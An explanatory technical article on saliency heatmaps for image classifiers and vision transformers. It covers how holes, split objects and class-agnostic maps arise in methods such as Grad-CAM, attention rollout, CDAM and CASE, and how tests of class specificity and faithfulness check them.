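# Gaps, split objects and missing class information in explanation heatmaps: how they arise and how they are checked

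## What an explanation heatmap shows

An explanation heatmap, also called a saliency map or an attribution map, is a coloured overlay on an image that indicates how much each part mattered to a model's output. Most heatmaps are made for image classifiers, which take a picture and return a score for every class on a fixed list. Most also come from "post hoc" methods, which examine a classifier after training and leave it unchanged. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for computer vision, describes medical uses such as diagnosing glaucoma and reading chest X-rays. In these cases, a physician may want to know whether a prediction rests on diseased tissue or on something else in the picture.

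A heatmap concerns one class at a time, called the target class. The usual example is a photograph of a dog and a cat. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) computed two heatmaps for such a photograph, one for the class "boxer" and one for the class "tiger cat". The boxer heatmap highlighted the dog and left the cat dark, and the tiger cat heatmap did the reverse. The maps differ because the parts of a picture that count towards "boxer" need not count towards "tiger cat".

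### Scores and gradients

A classifier first computes a number for each class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For the photograph that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the probability of "boxer" was 0.40, which left 0.60 for "tiger cat" and all the other classes combined.

Heatmap methods usually explain the logit and not the probability, because the probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. Suppose a classifier has only two classes and gives the photograph a logit of 6 for dog and 5 for cat. Softmax makes that a 73% probability of dog. If we cover the cat and its logit falls to 2, the probability of dog rises to 98%, although the dog logit is still 6. A heatmap of the probability would mix evidence for the dog with missing evidence for the cat. Sarpong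 and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, accordingly treat attribution as dividing credit for a single number, such as the target class's logit, among the input's features, which for an image are pixels or patches.

Many methods do this with the gradient of the logit. For each pixel, or each number inside the network, the gradient gives how fast the logit would rise or fall if that number alone changed slightly. Standard software computes all these rates in one backward pass through the network.

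### Patches, tokens and attention

What a method can score depends on how the classifier handles space. A convolutional network, the older design, slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in late layers tend to respond to whole object parts, such as an ear, and their grids are coarse. In the two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly studied, the grids in the last convolutional layers are 14 × 14.

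*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which works without convolutional layers. The model cuts the image into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 colour values (16 × 16 pixels with three colour channels), which the network converts into a vector called the patch's token. It then adds a vector that encodes the patch's position, because the later layers have no built-in information about which patches were adjacent. The sequence also includes a class token, which does not correspond to any patch. After the last layer, the model computes all its logits from the class token alone.

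Information from the dog's patches can therefore reach the dog logit only if the class token picks it up through attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a weight on every token in the sequence, with the weights adding up to one, and mixes the tokens' contents in those proportions. It adds the mixture to what the token already held, through a residual or skip connection. The base model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues repeats this in 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that compute separate sets of weights in parallel, which makes 144 sets for one image. An attention map shows the class token's weights on the 196 patches from one of these sets, laid out as a 14 × 14 grid.

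People often use attention maps as heatmaps, but attention weights do not always correspond to the importance of a feature, as the overview *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) cautions. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that every token accumulates context each time attention operates. By the last layer, the token at the position of the dog's ear also carries information from elsewhere in the image. A large weight on that token colours the ear in the heatmap, even though the weight may be due to that other information. The weights also don't show what the tokens contain or how later parts of the network use it.

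### From scores to a coloured picture

The first step in making a heatmap is to choose a target class, often the one with the highest score, though any class on the list can be used. For the photograph of the two animals, the target class could be "dog".

The method then gives each location a score. Four families of methods do this in different ways:

- Gradient methods score a pixel by how strongly a slight change in it would move the target logit.
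- Class activation mapping methods, which include Grad-CAM, add up the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, each weighted by how much it counts towards the target class.
- Attention methods score a patch by the weight with which the class token draws on it.
- Perturbation methods hide or alter parts of the image, run the classifier again, and score each part by the change in the output.

Some methods belong to more than one of these groups. Chefer and colleagues' method, for instance, combines attention with gradients. Different methods can also disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A value of 1 would mean that both methods ranked the features identically.) Sarpong and Commey argue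 that every method makes assumptions and that readers should interpret a heatmap with those assumptions in mind. In perturbation, for example, hiding the dog's head means replacing it with something. A black square, a blur and an average colour are different definitions of an absent head and can give different scores.

For a vision transformer, a heatmap method has to combine many layers and heads into a single grid. The simplest way is to average them. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), follows the attention weights from layer to layer and accounts for the residual connections. Chefer and colleagues object that plain averaging across layers blurs the signal, and that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens because it assumes that attention combines linearly from one layer to the next. The way a method merges the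 layers can therefore change which patches are bright, even though the classifier's computation is the same.

A minority of methods then group patches with similar tokens into regions, keep the region they treat as the object, and set everything else to zero.

The grid has only 196 scores for the image's 50,176 pixels, or one score for every 256 pixels. Methods commonly enlarge the grid with bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between neighbouring scores with intermediate values. This step produces the soft, rounded contours seen in many heatmaps, but the scores contain no detail finer than a patch.

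The last steps are rescaling and colouring. A common method sets the lowest score in the map to 0 and the highest to 1, then assigns colours along that range. Red in such a map means "high compared with the rest of this map", so some area would be red even if the photograph contained almost no evidence for the target class. Dark areas are also ambiguous, because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero before display. A patch that counts against "dog" therefore looks as dark as one that makes no difference. The colour scheme needs checking too, because it can vary within a single figure. In one figure by Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks high scores in the Grad-CAM panels, while blue marks the evidence for the class in neighbouring panels made by hiding parts of the image.

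### Holes and split objects

People usually want a heatmap to be class-specific and dense. A heatmap is class-specific if it changes with the target class to match the evidence for that class. When the target switches from dog to cat, for example, the highlight should move from the dog to whatever counts towards "cat". A heatmap that stays the same for every target class is class-agnostic. A heatmap is dense if it covers an object without holes, but this does not show that the classifier used the whole object.

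A heatmap may not be dense because it has a local discontinuity, which is a low-scoring hole or break inside an object whose surrounding parts score high. It can also split an object, highlighting one part but not another, often along a boundary of colour or texture.

*R-Cut* (Niu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proposes a two-part heatmap method for vision transformers and runs each part separately. In this experiment, neither part alone gave a heatmap that was both locally dense and specific to the target class. One part, built to follow the target class, left a gap in the heatmap of a dog by leaving its chest dark. The other gave locally dense maps that did not depend on the class, and it split a desk by treating the brown top and black drawer as separate things, which the paper attributes to the use of colour in the computation.

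Either result is a defect only relative to an outline of the object, and a person decides what that outline includes, such as the dog's chest or the desk's drawer. Niu and colleagues, for example, expect the explanation for the desk picture to cover the entire table area. But a classifier trained on image labels only has to produce the right class name, and it can do well at that by recognising desks from their tops alone.

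### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms "plausibility" and "faithfulness" separate what a person expects from what a classifier does. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws this distinction for models that process text, but it also applies to images. A heatmap is faithful to the extent that its scores match what the model relied on.

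An explanation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over text that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions with them, even though the highlighted words played no part in the model's output. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility. They say the same of evaluation against labels that people have provided, which would include an outline drawn around a dog.

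An explanation can also look wrong but be informative. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which seem irrelevant to profession. But 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the classifier had been mislabelling female doctors as nurses. When the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping its size the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement is consistent with the heatmaps, although balancing the training set might have helped anyway. A method tuned to produce plausible maps might have hidden the problem by highlighting the white coats instead.

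Plausibility still has some value. Chefer and colleagues note that the field has not settled whether a heatmap should contain all the pixels of the recognised object or only the sparse locations that make the predicted label score highest. Covering the whole object makes a better impression on people and helps when the map feeds another task, such as cutting the object out of the picture. A map that covers the whole dog is useful for finding it, but a few bright patches on the muzzle may better explain why the classifier answered "dog", if the muzzle decided it.

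Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates a model and so must lose information, and they want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input. Heatmaps lose information by giving each location its own score, which fits best when locations contribute independently. Suppose a classifier needs to see only one of a dog's ears. Covering either ear alone changes its output very little, but covering both changes it a great deal, and a separate score for each ear can't represent this.

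There are two possible explanations for the dark chest. The dog logit may depend on the chest, with the heatmap method losing that dependence somewhere between scoring and colouring. Or the classifier may have reached "dog" from the head alone, in which case the dark chest is correct and filling it in would make the map look better but less faithful. Both cases can produce the same heatmap. Niu and colleagues count the hole as an error of the method. They tested their maps by masking parts of images and recording the change in the classifier's confidence, but they report those results as averages over whole datasets, which cannot show what the chest contributed in this image. For the desk, one possible cause is known, because the heatmap method used colour to group the patches, but this does not show that the classifier relied on the drawer. Deciding either case requires evidence from the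 classifier, such as how far the logit falls after covering the chest or the drawer.

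## Whether the heatmap changes with the class

A dark patch over the dog's chest in a heatmap for "dog" is evidence about the dog logit only if the heatmap depends on that logit. A class-agnostic heatmap doesn't, so its gaps can't show what the score for "dog" or any other particular class depends on. Before interpreting a gap, we need to know where the target class enters the computation and whether changing it visibly changes the heatmap.

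### Attention maps and rollout

A vision transformer computes class scores only in its last step, when it multiplies the final class token z by a separate weight vector for each class and adds a constant: y_c = w_c · z + b_c. Everything before that step is the same whichever class we want to explain.

Raw attention belongs to that earlier part. Each attention head derives three vectors from every token, called a query, a key and a value. The values are the contents that the head mixes, and comparing queries with keys gives the weights:

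A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K contain all the queries and keys, each of length d. A raw attention map is the class token's row of A, usually from the last layer and averaged over the heads. The formula contains no logit or class weights, so a photograph has the same map for every target class.

Attention rollout combines all the layers but adds no class. To account for the residual connections, *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* averages each layer's attention matrix A_l with the identity matrix I, which stands for a token's own content:

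Â_l = 0.5 A_l + 0.5 I

rollout = Â_L · … · Â_2 · Â_1

The multiplication adds up every route from the image to the class token. If 0.2 of the class token's content comes from some token in layer 2, and 0.5 of that token's content came from the dog's ear in layer 1, this route adds 0.1 to the ear's score. As Chefer and colleagues observe, the result for a given image is the same whichever class is being explained.

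Mondal and Jagtap (2026) give a different reason for rollout's class-agnostic maps in *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review of transformer failures. They say rollout ignores skip connections and non-linear activations. But the formula does include skip connections, which the identity matrix represents. Modelling the layers more exactly would also still give one map per image if the calculation used no class score.

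A class-agnostic map can still be informative. Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation between these changes and the rollout scores averaged 0.71, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. For a sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

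The verb task has only two answers, so a word that makes one more probable makes the other less probable by the same amount, and one map can serve for both. This no longer holds with hundreds of classes, where the cat's face may matter a great deal for "cat" and hardly at all for "dog".

### Evidence for a class and evidence against it

Attention weights also have no sign, because softmax never returns a negative number. Yet a patch can count against a class. If we treat the rest of the network as linear, patch i contributes the following amount to logit c through one head of the last attention layer:

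α_i × (v_i · g_c)

Here α_i is the attention weight, v_i is the patch's value vector, and g_c is the gradient of the logit with respect to the mixture the head produces. The weight α_i is positive and the same for every class. The product's sign and its dependence on the class both come from the second factor, which an attention map leaves out.

Suppose the class token places a weight of 0.4 on the cat's face, and the second factor is 3 for "cat" and −2 for "dog". The face then adds 1.2 to the cat logit and subtracts 0.8 from the dog logit. The attention map shows 0.4 in both cases.

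Combining layers can make this worse. Chefer and colleagues point out that rollout may give a patch a high score when its positive and negative contributions should cancel out. If one route from the patch adds 0.3 to the dog logit and another subtracts 0.3, the patch has no net effect, but rollout adds the weights along both routes.

### Two methods that use the class score

In Grad-CAM, the class enters through gradients. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) defines the weight of each feature map (or channel) A_k as the gradient of the target class's score with respect to that channel, averaged over all positions. After the weighted sum, a function called ReLU sets negative values to zero:

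w_k = average over positions of ∂y_c / ∂A_k

heatmap = ReLU(w_1 A_1 + w_2 A_2 + … + w_K A_K)

All the class information is in the weights, one number for each channel. The channels contain all the spatial detail and are the same for every class.

Grad-CAM must be adapted for a vision transformer. The model's logits depend only on the final class token, so the gradient is zero at every patch token output by the last layer. Chefer and colleagues therefore applied Grad-CAM to the class token's attention in the last attention layer.

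Their own method keeps rollout's multiplication but replaces the attention matrix of each block b (an attention layer with the layers that go with it):

Ā_b = I + average over heads of (∇A_b ⊙ R_b)⁺

∇A_b is the gradient of the target class's score with respect to the attention weights, ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative products to zero. R_b is "relevance", which starts as 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class. The method passes relevance back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among each layer's inputs according to their contributions, so the total stays at 1. The target class therefore affects the map through both the gradient and the starting relevance. The finished map doesn't show evidence against the class, because the method removes it at every block.

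To test for class information, Chefer and colleagues masked pixels from the highest score to the lowest and measured the area under the classifier's accuracy curve, where lower is better. They did this with heatmaps for the predicted class and then for the true class. A class-specific method should do better with the true class, and theirs improved from 17.03 to 16.04. The gain is small, but only misclassified images can contribute to it, because the predicted and true classes are the same for all other images. "Partial" relevance propagation, an older method that also starts from the target class, scored 19.64 both times.

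### How the class can enter and make little difference

The older method's result shows that a class score in the formula does not guarantee a class-specific map. A small Grad-CAM example shows how this happens. It uses one patch on the dog, one on the cat, and a layer with three channels. The first channel responds to fur and has the values (1, 1) on the dog and cat patches. The second responds to the dog's muzzle, with (0.3, 0), and the third to the cat's whiskers, with (0, 0.3). The channel weights are (1, 1, 0) for "dog" and (1, 0, 1) for "cat".

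The dog map is then (1 + 0.3, 1) = (1.3, 1.0), and the cat map is (1.0, 1.3). If the background scores zero, rescaling the dog map to run from 0 to 1 puts the dog at 1 and the cat at 0.77. Both animals look hot in both maps, though the highest score moves from one to the other.

Each heatmap correctly includes the fur, because fur raises both logits in this example. The maps look alike because the evidence that the classes share is larger than the evidence that separates them.

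Methods that trace a score back to the pixels can lose class information in another way. According to Chefer and colleagues, the most conspicuous regions of the image often blur the class-specific signal before it reaches the input. Grad-CAM avoids this by stopping at a late layer, which makes its map coarse.

A contrastive method instead subtracts what the classes have in common. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, modify Grad-CAM along these lines. They use held-out images to find the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class, and average the gradients of those classes into one vector, ḡ. They then remove from the target's gradient g the part that points in the same direction:

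g⊥ = g − (g · ḡ / ‖ḡ‖²) ḡ

In the example, if "cat" is the only contrast class and we treat the channel weights as the gradients, g · ḡ is 1 and ‖ḡ‖² is 2, so we subtract half the cat weights from the dog weights. That leaves (0.5, 1, −0.5), and the dog map changes from (1.3, 1.0) to (0.8, 0.35). The cat patch's score falls from 77% to 44% of the dog patch's score.

The new weights also change what the map means. The Grad-CAM map shows what raises the dog logit, while the CASE map shows what separates dog from cat. In the CASE map, fur counts for half as much and whiskers count against "dog", although the dog logit still depends on fur as strongly as before and does not depend on whiskers. If the chest is dark in a CASE map, the classifier may therefore still use it for "dog" but also use it for the classes it confuses with dogs.

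### The overlap test

Williamson and colleagues also devised a test of whether a method's maps change with the class. For each image, they made one heatmap for the highest-scoring class and one for the runner-up. They took the top 5% of pixels in each, about 2,500 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, and computed the share that the two selections had in common. Two random selections would overlap by 5% on average, and identical maps by 100%.

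The researchers used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test of the null hypothesis that the median overlap is 50% or more. The test ranks the images by how far their overlap is from 50% and compares those below with those above. A p-value under 0.05 rejects the null hypothesis and counts as a pass. They applied the test to CASE and five methods related to Grad-CAM on four convolutional networks: ConvNeXt-Large, DenseNet-201, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. For each network and dataset, they sampled 1,000 validation images and kept those that the network classified correctly.

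The table below gives the p-values for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. DenseNet has two columns because the researchers repeated its test on a different layer.

| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.8734 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0179 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
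| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

CASE passed everywhere. Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet, and only at one of the two layers.

Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not prove that the maps are equal. Grad-CAM's p-value of 0.8734 on ConvNeXt is inconclusive. The p-values of 1 are stronger evidence, because in a one-sided test they mean that the overlaps were mostly above 50%. But a method with a typical overlap of 60% would get the same result, and 40% of its brightest pixels would still change with the class. The test is also easy to pass, since a typical overlap of 45% is enough.

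The DenseNet results depended heavily on the choice of layer. At the last convolution, all six methods passed, and they passed again each of the five times Williamson and colleagues retrained the network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images. At the final normalisation layer, directly before the classifier's output stage, four of the six failed on ImageNet. An average of fewer than 20 channels per class were active at the last convolution, so different classes can depend on different channels. At the normalisation layer, the average was around 1,050.

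Williamson and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the sparser layer. But the normalisation layer also gathers features from earlier layers, so a map made at the last convolution covers only part of the evidence that reaches the classifier. That map may be more class-specific because it leaves out much of what the classes share.

The overlap test can't settle that question, since it contains no check on whether the highlighted pixels matter. A program that drew random heatmaps would pass easily. The researchers therefore ran a second test, in which they masked the top 5% of pixels and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. The results for CASE were mixed:

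- On ConvNeXt, the mean fall was 0.205 for CASE, significantly more than for Ablation-CAM (0.170) and LayerCAM (0.169). Score-CAM reached 0.206.
- On DenseNet and ResNet, no method differed significantly from CASE.
- On VGG, LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) did significantly better than CASE (0.132). The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE here, but its table gives Grad-CAM++ a lower figure, 0.102.

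Williamson and colleagues' explanation for the VGG result is that masking pixels that support several classes can lower the network's confidence more than masking pixels that distinguish one class from the others. They did not test vision transformers.

### When the same pixels are the right answer

The main objection to the overlap test is that it compares the two highest-scoring classes, which are often closely related. Two similar species of bird may differ only in the colour of the head, and a classifier that separates them well would rely on the head for both. A heatmap shows only where the evidence is, so the correct maps for the two species could overlap almost completely, and a method that reduced this overlap would be less faithful to the classifier.

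Williamson and colleagues accept part of this. They expect maps for "terrier" and "poodle" to differ less than maps for "airplane" and "barbell", but their test applies the same 50% threshold to every pair.

A test of whether the heatmap changes with the class should use images where the classes appear in different places. If a photograph shows a dog on the left and a cat on the right, and a method highlights the same pixels for both classes, the resemblance between dogs and cats can't explain the result unless the classifier itself confuses the two animals.

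In the grid pointing game, the tester takes several pictures of different classes that the classifier recognises with confidence and joins them into a grid, for example two by two. The method produces a heatmap for each class in the grid, and its score is the share of the positive values that falls inside the correct cell. A class-agnostic method can't average more than 25% in a two-by-two grid, because it produces the same map for all four classes and that map's shares in the four cells add up to 100%.

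The game tests the classifier on a grid of four pictures, which is unlike the images it was trained on. In a vision transformer, attention can also carry information between cells, so some evidence for "dog" may lie outside the dog's cell. And the score depends only on which cell the heatmap highlights, so a heatmap that highlights the grass around the dog gets a full score, as does one with a gap over the dog's chest.

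### Signed maps

Photographs with several objects can be used instead of the artificial grid. For *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023), Brocki, Binda and Chung selected 1,000 such images from ImageNet and removed cases where two labels meant the same object, such as "notebook" and "laptop".

They were testing a method that gives attention maps both a class and a sign. The class-discriminative attention map (CDAM) scores token i for class c as

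S_i,c = Σ_j T_ij × ∂y_c / ∂T_ij

where T_ij is the j-th number in the token as it enters the last attention layer. Multiplying each number by its gradient estimates how much the token contributes to the logit, and the estimate would be exact if the logit depended on the tokens linearly. A positive score is evidence for the class and a negative one is evidence against it. A token to which the class token pays no attention scores zero, as in an ordinary attention map. A variant called Smooth CDAM averages 50 such maps after adding a little random noise to the tokens.

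For each method, Brocki and colleagues blurred pixels from most to least important and then from least to most important, and recorded the logit of one of the two classes in the picture. The area between the two curves is large if the ranking matches what the logit depends on. They then repeated the test with the heatmap for the other class, still recording the first class's logit. If the method is class-agnostic, swapping the heatmaps doesn't change the area.

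The first column of the table shows the area with the correct heatmap, and the last shows how much of that area is lost with the wrong heatmap. The middle column is the first minus the last.

| Method | Heatmap for the correct class | Heatmap for the wrong class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | 393 | 393 | 0 |
| Partial relevance propagation | 348 | 345 | 3 |
| Relevance propagation | 643 | 350 | 293 |
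| Input × gradient | 439 | 6 | 433 |
| Integrated gradients | 574 | 34 | 540 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | −38 | 681 |
| CDAM | 632 | −107 | 739 |
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 4 | 823 |

"Relevance propagation" here is a related method by Chefer and colleagues that multiplies attention by its gradient. Its wrong-class heatmap still does more than half as well as its correct one, so much of what it highlights is common to both objects. CDAM's wrong-class heatmap does worse than having no ranking, because the pixels that count for one object tend to count against the other. Plain CDAM had a larger difference between the two heatmaps' scores than Grad-CAM but did slightly worse with the correct heatmap, so a large difference does not guarantee the most faithful map.

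The table shows that input × gradient and integrated gradients lost nearly all their value with the wrong class in Brocki and colleagues' measurements. Yet Chefer and colleagues had observed that these methods give similar maps for every class, and Brocki and colleagues had the same impression when they compared such maps for a burger and a hot dog. Maps that look alike can evidently rank the pixels differently, so inspecting a few examples by eye is a poor test of class information.

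Brocki and colleagues trained a classifier to divide nodules in lung scans into benign and malignant. Its attention maps almost always highlighted the nodule in either case, so a doctor could learn from such a map that the nodule drew attention, but not which parts of it suggested cancer. CDAM gives those parts positive or negative scores, but it explains only the last block and the classifier attached to it, not the earlier layers that produced the tokens.

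In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) extend signed scores to more of the network. Their bidirectional method, BiCAM, multiplies each patch's attention weight by the product of its value vector and the gradient, as in the formula for α_i above, and sums the results over the last two thirds of the layers. It never applies ReLU. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the heatmap for "tusker" is red on the elephant and blue on the zebra, and the heatmap for "zebra" reverses the colours.

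Su and Luo measured faithfulness by removing patches in both orders, much as Brocki and colleagues did. On ImageNet images, BiCAM scored 0.382 and attention rollout scored 0.269, about 70% of BiCAM's score. On images from the VOC dataset that contain two classes, BiCAM scored 0.463 and rollout scored 0.148, about 32% of BiCAM's score. We would expect this drop if a map without class information works tolerably for a single object but fails when the model has two to distinguish. AG-CAM, which also uses class gradients, scored 0.427 on the two-class images, much closer to BiCAM.

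The blue areas were harder to validate than the red ones. Su and Luo compared them with outlines of the other objects in the picture, using intersection over union, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The result was 0.259 on VOC and 0.114 on COCO, another dataset of scenes with several objects, compared with 0.370 and 0.297 for the red areas and the target object. Su and Luo also caution that a negative score means that a very small change in that direction would lower the logit, not that the logit would rise if the zebra were absent.

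They also chose settings that favoured tidy maps. One setting controls how evenly the method spreads its attention weights. The value they chose gave the best match with the objects' outlines on VOC (0.370) and a faithfulness score of 0.463. A higher value raised faithfulness to 0.490 but cut the match to 0.206.

*Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2023) redesigns every component of the transformer so that, for any image x, the whole calculation reduces to a single matrix W(x) multiplied by the image. Each class has its own row in the matrix, and the heatmap for a class is that row multiplied by the pixel values. The scores in the heatmap add up to the class's logit, so no contribution is left out. The method requires training a model of this kind and can't explain an existing one.

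### Choosing the comparison

For the two similar birds, a signed map may not help much, because both classes depend on the same head. A more useful question is what makes this bird one species and not the other. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, answer it without using a class score. The user chooses a reference group of images, such as photographs of the other species. DiffCAM averages each channel over its positions, which turns every image into a list of numbers, and then computes the channel weights as

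w = S⁻¹(z − μ)

where z is the list for the image in question, μ is the reference group's average, and S measures how much the reference images vary among themselves. A channel gets a large weight if the image differs from the group in a respect in which the group's members resemble each other. The heatmap is the sum of the channels with these weights.

Li and colleagues give the example of a student who fails a language test despite a good writing score. A model that relies mainly on writing has a steep gradient for the writing score, so a Grad-CAM-style explanation attributes the failure to writing. DiffCAM compares the student with those who passed and attributes the failure to reading, where the student falls short.

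Because DiffCAM's formula leaves out the class weights, it can highlight a difference that the classifier ignores. If the student also had unusually large feet and the data included shoe size, shoe size would count as a distinguishing feature too. Li and colleagues found DiffCAM's faithfulness competitive with that of other methods on ImageNet, which suggests that the problem is limited there.

DiffCAM was also tested on photographs of birds with annotated body parts, where the correct answer is the set of parts that distinguish two species. When the second species was chosen at random, 83% of what DiffCAM highlighted was correct, compared with 81% for GALORE, an earlier contrastive method. When the second species was a similar one, the figures fell to 61% and 60%. Similar species have fewer distinguishing parts, which may explain some of the fall. DiffCAM also found only 17% of those parts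 for similar species, so a dark area in its heatmap is weak evidence that the two birds look the same there.

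## Gaps that the explanation method creates

The explanation method, rather than the classifier, can create gaps in a heatmap, even one that changes correctly with the target class. The method scores patches, follows gradients or hides parts of the image, and then rescales the result. Each step can darken a patch that the dog logit depends on. Some steps also produce stray spots, bright patches where the image shows nothing relevant to the class.

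### Patches scored one at a time

Once Grad-CAM has its channel weights, it computes the score at each position from the numbers at that position alone. It does not compare the score of the dog's chest with the scores of the head and belly around it, so a small fluctuation can darken a single patch in a bright region. Scoring each position separately is not a mistake in itself, because a classifier may well use one patch and not its neighbour.

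Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, measured this kind of fragmentation in sparse autoencoders, which are tools that break a model's activations into features. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions d_1, d_2 and so on, ideally one for each visual concept, and rewrites each patch's token h as a sum of a few of them:

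h ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_c d_c

Most z values are zero. The values of one feature across all patches form a map of where it is active. This map is not a class heatmap, because it is computed without a logit, but it shows how scoring each patch separately creates holes. In the "TopK" version, the tool keeps only the largest values on each patch, 16 of them in the main experiments, and sets the rest to zero. If a feature for fur ranks 16th on one patch and 17th on the next, the map has a hole at the second patch even if the two values were almost equal.

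Training does not penalise this. The tool's training objective adds up a separate loss for each patch, so shuffling the patches leaves the total unchanged, as Mencattini and colleagues prove. But patches in real images are not independent. When the researchers predicted a patch's activation from other patches in the same image, its neighbours predicted it better than the same number of randomly chosen patches.

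For the main experiment, they used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and ADE20K, a set of scenes in which people have labelled every pixel. They gave each autoencoder 3,072 features and compared four ways of enforcing sparsity. Their measure of fragmentation, region coherence, compares the full list of z values on one patch with the list on another:

coherence = 100 × average over distances of (similarity within regions − similarity between regions)

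The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, after subtracting the image's average. "Within" means both patches belong to the same labelled region, such as the ceiling. Comparing pairs at equal distances matters because patches in the same region tend to be closer together, which by itself would raise their similarity.

The standard TopK autoencoder scored 15.5, meaning that two patches of the same ceiling were on average only 0.155 more alike than a ceiling patch and a wall patch the same distance apart. Its maps of large regions such as ceilings, water and grass often had holes or broke into disconnected pieces.

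The proposed remedy, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's features into a smooth part s, estimated from the 12 nearest patches, and a local part that explains what is left over. During training it adds a penalty for differences between neighbouring smooth parts:

penalty = μ × sum over neighbouring patches i and j of ‖s_i − s_j‖²

A second penalty discourages the local part from being smooth, so that the two parts do not learn the same thing. With TopK, coherence rose to 25.9. Each class's best feature also matched the class's labelled area better, reaching 65.4% of the score of a simple classifier trained on the same tokens, up from 57.5%. However, the features explained 52.4% of the variation in the tokens, down from 70.4%.

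These results can't show that the original holes were errors, because people drew the regions. A separate experiment on synthetic data gives better evidence, because the researchers knew which features were active on each patch. Spatial-SAE identified those features more accurately than the standard TopK tool in all 300 comparisons. However, the researchers had built spatially smooth concepts into the data, which favours a tool designed for them. Smoothness may also not be the whole explanation. Mencattini and colleagues point out that, with a limited number of features per patch, pieces of a concept can reconstruct the tokens better than the whole concept does.

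If the feature's value on the dark patch was just below the 16th largest before the cut-off, the cut-off made the hole. Retraining the tool to allow more features per patch does not solve the problem. With 256 features per patch, the standard TopK tool's match with the labelled areas fell from 57.5% to 48.0%.

### Peaks from softmax

Attention-based methods have a further source of holes, because softmax exaggerates differences between scores. Suppose one attention head compares the class token with four patches:

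| Patch | Raw score | After softmax | After sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wall | 4 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Dog's head | 2 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Dog's chest | 1 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Floor | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

After softmax, the chest has 5% of the wall's weight and would look black next to it. The sigmoid function, which converts each score separately to a value between 0 and 1, gives the chest 74% of the wall's weight.

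Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, found such peaks on plain backgrounds in maps from attention rollout and from Chefer and colleagues' method. They argue that the peaks arise because similar patches in a uniform area get high attention scores, which softmax then amplifies. Their own method passes the raw scores through a sigmoid, multiplies them by the positive part of the target class's gradient, and sums the results over all layers and heads.

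One ImageNet test compared the area above half the maximum score in each heatmap with boxes people had drawn around the objects. With Chefer and colleagues' method, 91% of this area was inside the boxes, but it covered only 22% of the object area. With Leem and Seo's method, 83% was inside the boxes, and it covered 63% of the object area.

Faithfulness, or how well the heatmap reflects what the classifier used, improved much less. Leem and Seo tested it by removing pixels in both orders, much as Brocki and colleagues did. Leem and Seo's method covered nearly three times as much of the object as Chefer and colleagues' method, but its score was only 8% higher (0.369 compared with 0.340). Rollout scored 0.269. The methods also differ in how they follow gradients, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sigmoid.

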